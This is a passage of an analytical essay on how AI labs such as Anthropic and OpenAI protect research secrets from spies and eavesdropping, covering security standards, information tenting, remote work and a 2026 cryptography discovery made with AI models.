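The standard also leaves out the attackers most likely to plant a microphone. It covers criminals, industrial spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by state-backed groups, but not state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic broadened a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes every insider working for a state, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

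The standard therefore does not cover a researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service, even one who has never had access to the weights. Presumably it does not cover a cleaner who plants a bug for that service either.

Anthropic left out these state operations because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This reasoning makes sense for weapons, since a state that can mount such an operation probably has weapons experts already. It is less convincing for research ideas, because a state with a large AI industry could gain the most from stealing a better training method.

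But ASL-3 is a standard for protecting weights, and Anthropic says it is only part of the company's security, which also covers other intellectual property. Anthropic may well be defending its research against foreign spies, even though it hasn't made doing so a condition for releasing a model.

### A secure research environment without the walls

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy and moved its detailed security goals into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy has changed several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

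The first roadmap came closer to the problem of spoken ideas than the earlier documents had. It listed seven candidates for ambitious security projects, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves. One was to identify the company's most valuable algorithmic secrets and find a way to protect them better. Another was to try continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. By April Anthropic had started neither of these, but it had started one other project from the list and one that was not on it.

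Anthropic could still have learned something about secure rooms from one of the chosen projects, in which it wanted to simulate, on a very small scale, how its research would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of the computer systems and run work on them to measure the loss of productivity. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls" because it had given priority to other work.

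Anthropic may therefore know how much isolated computers slow its researchers down, but the experiment would not have shown how they react to locking up their phones and walking to a windowless room. A lab could find that out without building an isolated network by asking one team to hold its research meetings that way for a month.

The same update set a new goal for physical security at data centres, because Anthropic is building its own, but set no equivalent public goal for the offices where Anthropic's researchers talk. Anthropic redacted the public version of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so it may leave out existing secure rooms or sweeps for listening devices. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so a spy with a source on the staff could probably find out what it contains.

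Anthropic also wants to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027. AI systems will search these records for signs of theft or sabotage. The searches could catch an employee copying files, which Google failed to do for a year and a half, but they would not catch someone repeating a conversation at home. The records would also be an attractive target for hackers, because they would bring together much of what a spy might otherwise try to pick up from many conversations.

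### OpenAI's tents

Most of what is known about OpenAI's office rules comes from a Financial Times article that relied on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) dates the article to 8 July 2025. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been improving its security since 2024 but sped up after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which locks and rules about conversation would not have prevented.

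OpenAI's new measures included stricter vetting of staff, fingerprint scanners at office doors and offline computers for some of its technology. Other systems could connect to the outside only with approval. Wilkins also mentions security airlocks in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, but they do not appear in the other accounts of the article cited here, so that detail is less certain.

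OpenAI's most important measure for speech is "information tenting", which lets only people in a sensitive project's "tent" know its details. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes limits on who could see sensitive algorithms and who could discuss projects in shared spaces. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff had to make sure that colleagues were in the tent before discussing the model in communal parts of the office.

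This rule keeps ideas from colleagues who don't need to know them, while soundproofing only keeps a conversation from people outside the room. A colleague who overhears an idea might mention it at a party or take a job at a competitor a month later. In the summer of 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some OpenAI developers signing bonuses of $100 million or more, according to Wilkins, so a rival could hire anyone who had overheard a valuable idea. The rule also costs almost nothing to introduce and can start the same day.

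It is harder to follow in an open office. Suppose five people sit within earshot of a researcher's desk and each has an 80 per cent chance of being in the tent:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

The researcher could speak freely only a third of the time, and would have to check all five neighbours first. To make the rule workable, the company has to seat the team together or give it its own room. If the only worry is other employees, the room needs a door but not the walls of a SCIF.

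Staff reportedly found the system difficult to work with. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentions increased friction among them, which any compartmentalization is likely to cause. The reports give no estimate of how much time OpenAI lost.

The rule also didn't keep the project secret, since Reuters reported on it two months before o1's release. If the restrictions were already in place, someone with access to the project may have talked, or the information may have leaked before the rules became strict.

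A hidden microphone also gets around the rule. If all five neighbours are in the tent, the researcher may describe the idea in full, and a bug under the desk will record it. Tenting therefore works well against gossip and casual recruitment by competitors, but it helps against a planted device only by reducing the number of places where people discuss the secret. A lab that then sweeps those few places for bugs would get more from both measures.

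OpenAI told the Financial Times that the changes were not a response to any particular breach. Another possible reason for stricter security was the $200 million contract it had signed with the US Department of Defense about a month earlier.

It is harder to judge from outside how Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI handle talk in their offices. The court cases involving Google and xAI revealed some of their defences against file theft, but a company can have such defences without any rule about conversation.

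### Three days out of four

AI researchers do not do all their talking in the office. Anthropic requires its staff to be there only about 25 per cent of the time, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year and does no more than the minimum, that leaves 1,500 hours elsewhere:

2,000 × 0.75 = 1,500 hours

Many people presumably come in more often, and much of that time is silent work. Still, sweeping Anthropic's offices for bugs can't protect a video call that one participant takes at home. A housemate who works for another lab may overhear half of the conversation, and a spy can target the employee whose flat has the thinnest walls. A lab has little right to search its employees' homes, and many of them would leave if it tried.

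The lab could instead reserve its most sensitive topics for days when everyone involved is in the building. This needs planning. If five researchers each came in on a random quarter of days, they would all be there together about once in a thousand days:

0.25^5 ≈ 0.1%

But a quarter of a five-day week is slightly more than one day, so a fixed weekly meeting would fit within Anthropic's present requirement. It would be harder to get people to save an idea they have on Wednesday night until the following Tuesday without posting it in the chat system.

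In August 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay at home for two days because it feared the guards at its offices might strike. The guards work for a contractor, Allied Universal, whose employees' union was negotiating for better pay. The union denied threatening a strike on those days, and TechRadar found no evidence that one took place.

The precaution was meant to keep staff safe, but it also shows how much an office's protection against bugs depends on outside workers. If the guards had walked out, researchers would have discussed their work from home while the offices sat empty and poorly guarded for two days, which would have been a good opportunity to plant a device. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, an event like this could justify an extra sweep before everyone came back.

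### A secret that a code-breaker could use

Most AI research is useful only to someone who can train a large model, but in the second half of 2026 the labs acquired secrets that a foreign intelligence service could use more directly.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Both companies were testing unreleased AI models at the time. The problem is mathematical, and it does not extend to the newer US standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

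Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement gives no details about who has access or where those people may discuss the findings.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' cryptography research to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies have not broken it, but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, asked them to pause the research. It also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

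A spy might benefit from overhearing only a few words. The government has already announced that one or more important cryptographic systems are weaker than experts thought, so other researchers know there is something to find. Researchers who learned the system's name would know where to look, and a sentence about the method could save them a great deal of searching. The Navier–Stokes rumour showed that AI agents can do a lot with a hint like that. Even the date of a discovery could help if it revealed which model made the discovery, which may be why the companies are keeping the dates secret.

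A way to break encryption may stay useful for longer than a training method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take years. Intelligence services can also store encrypted messages now and read them later. A leaked training method mainly harms the company that lost it, but a leaked way to break encryption could harm everyone who relied on that encryption. This is a reason not to let a lab choose the room solely by weighing its own costs.

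### A separate room for the cryptography team

These discussions seem to belong in a different room from ordinary training research. The team can be small, so few people would be inconvenienced. Ten people who each visit a secure room twice a day and lose five minutes per visit would lose 100 minutes a day in total, compared with almost 17 hours for 100 researchers. With so few people, a lab could ban all electronics and sweep the room before each important meeting. Training researchers, and the people who repair their screens, would also have no reason to enter a separate room.

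The best objection is that secrecy may not last long enough to be worth much. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others can probably do the same. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian argues that foreign companies will do whatever research Americans can't, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that China's AI models are 90 days behind American ones.

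If that is right, a new room built to the government's standard would be ready far too late. Such a room takes 12 to 24 months, so a lab that ordered one in December 2026 could move in at the end of 2027 at the earliest. The lab could use it for later discoveries, but for this one it would have to use an existing interior room or borrow a room from the government.

Borrowing a government room could exclude some of the people who understand the work best. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering requiring US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry, and requiring that the agency see significant findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. If the work became classified intelligence of the kind that requires a SCIF, the lab would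 have to use one, but an agency would then have a reason to sponsor it. Until then, a company-run room could admit anyone the company trusts.

Neither kind of room would protect the other copies of the secret. AI models helped find the weaknesses, so the method may also be in their logs, and someone with access to the same model might be able to repeat the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A team that locks up its phones to discuss a weakness would also need to keep the logs on isolated computers, preferably ones it can use without leaving the room.
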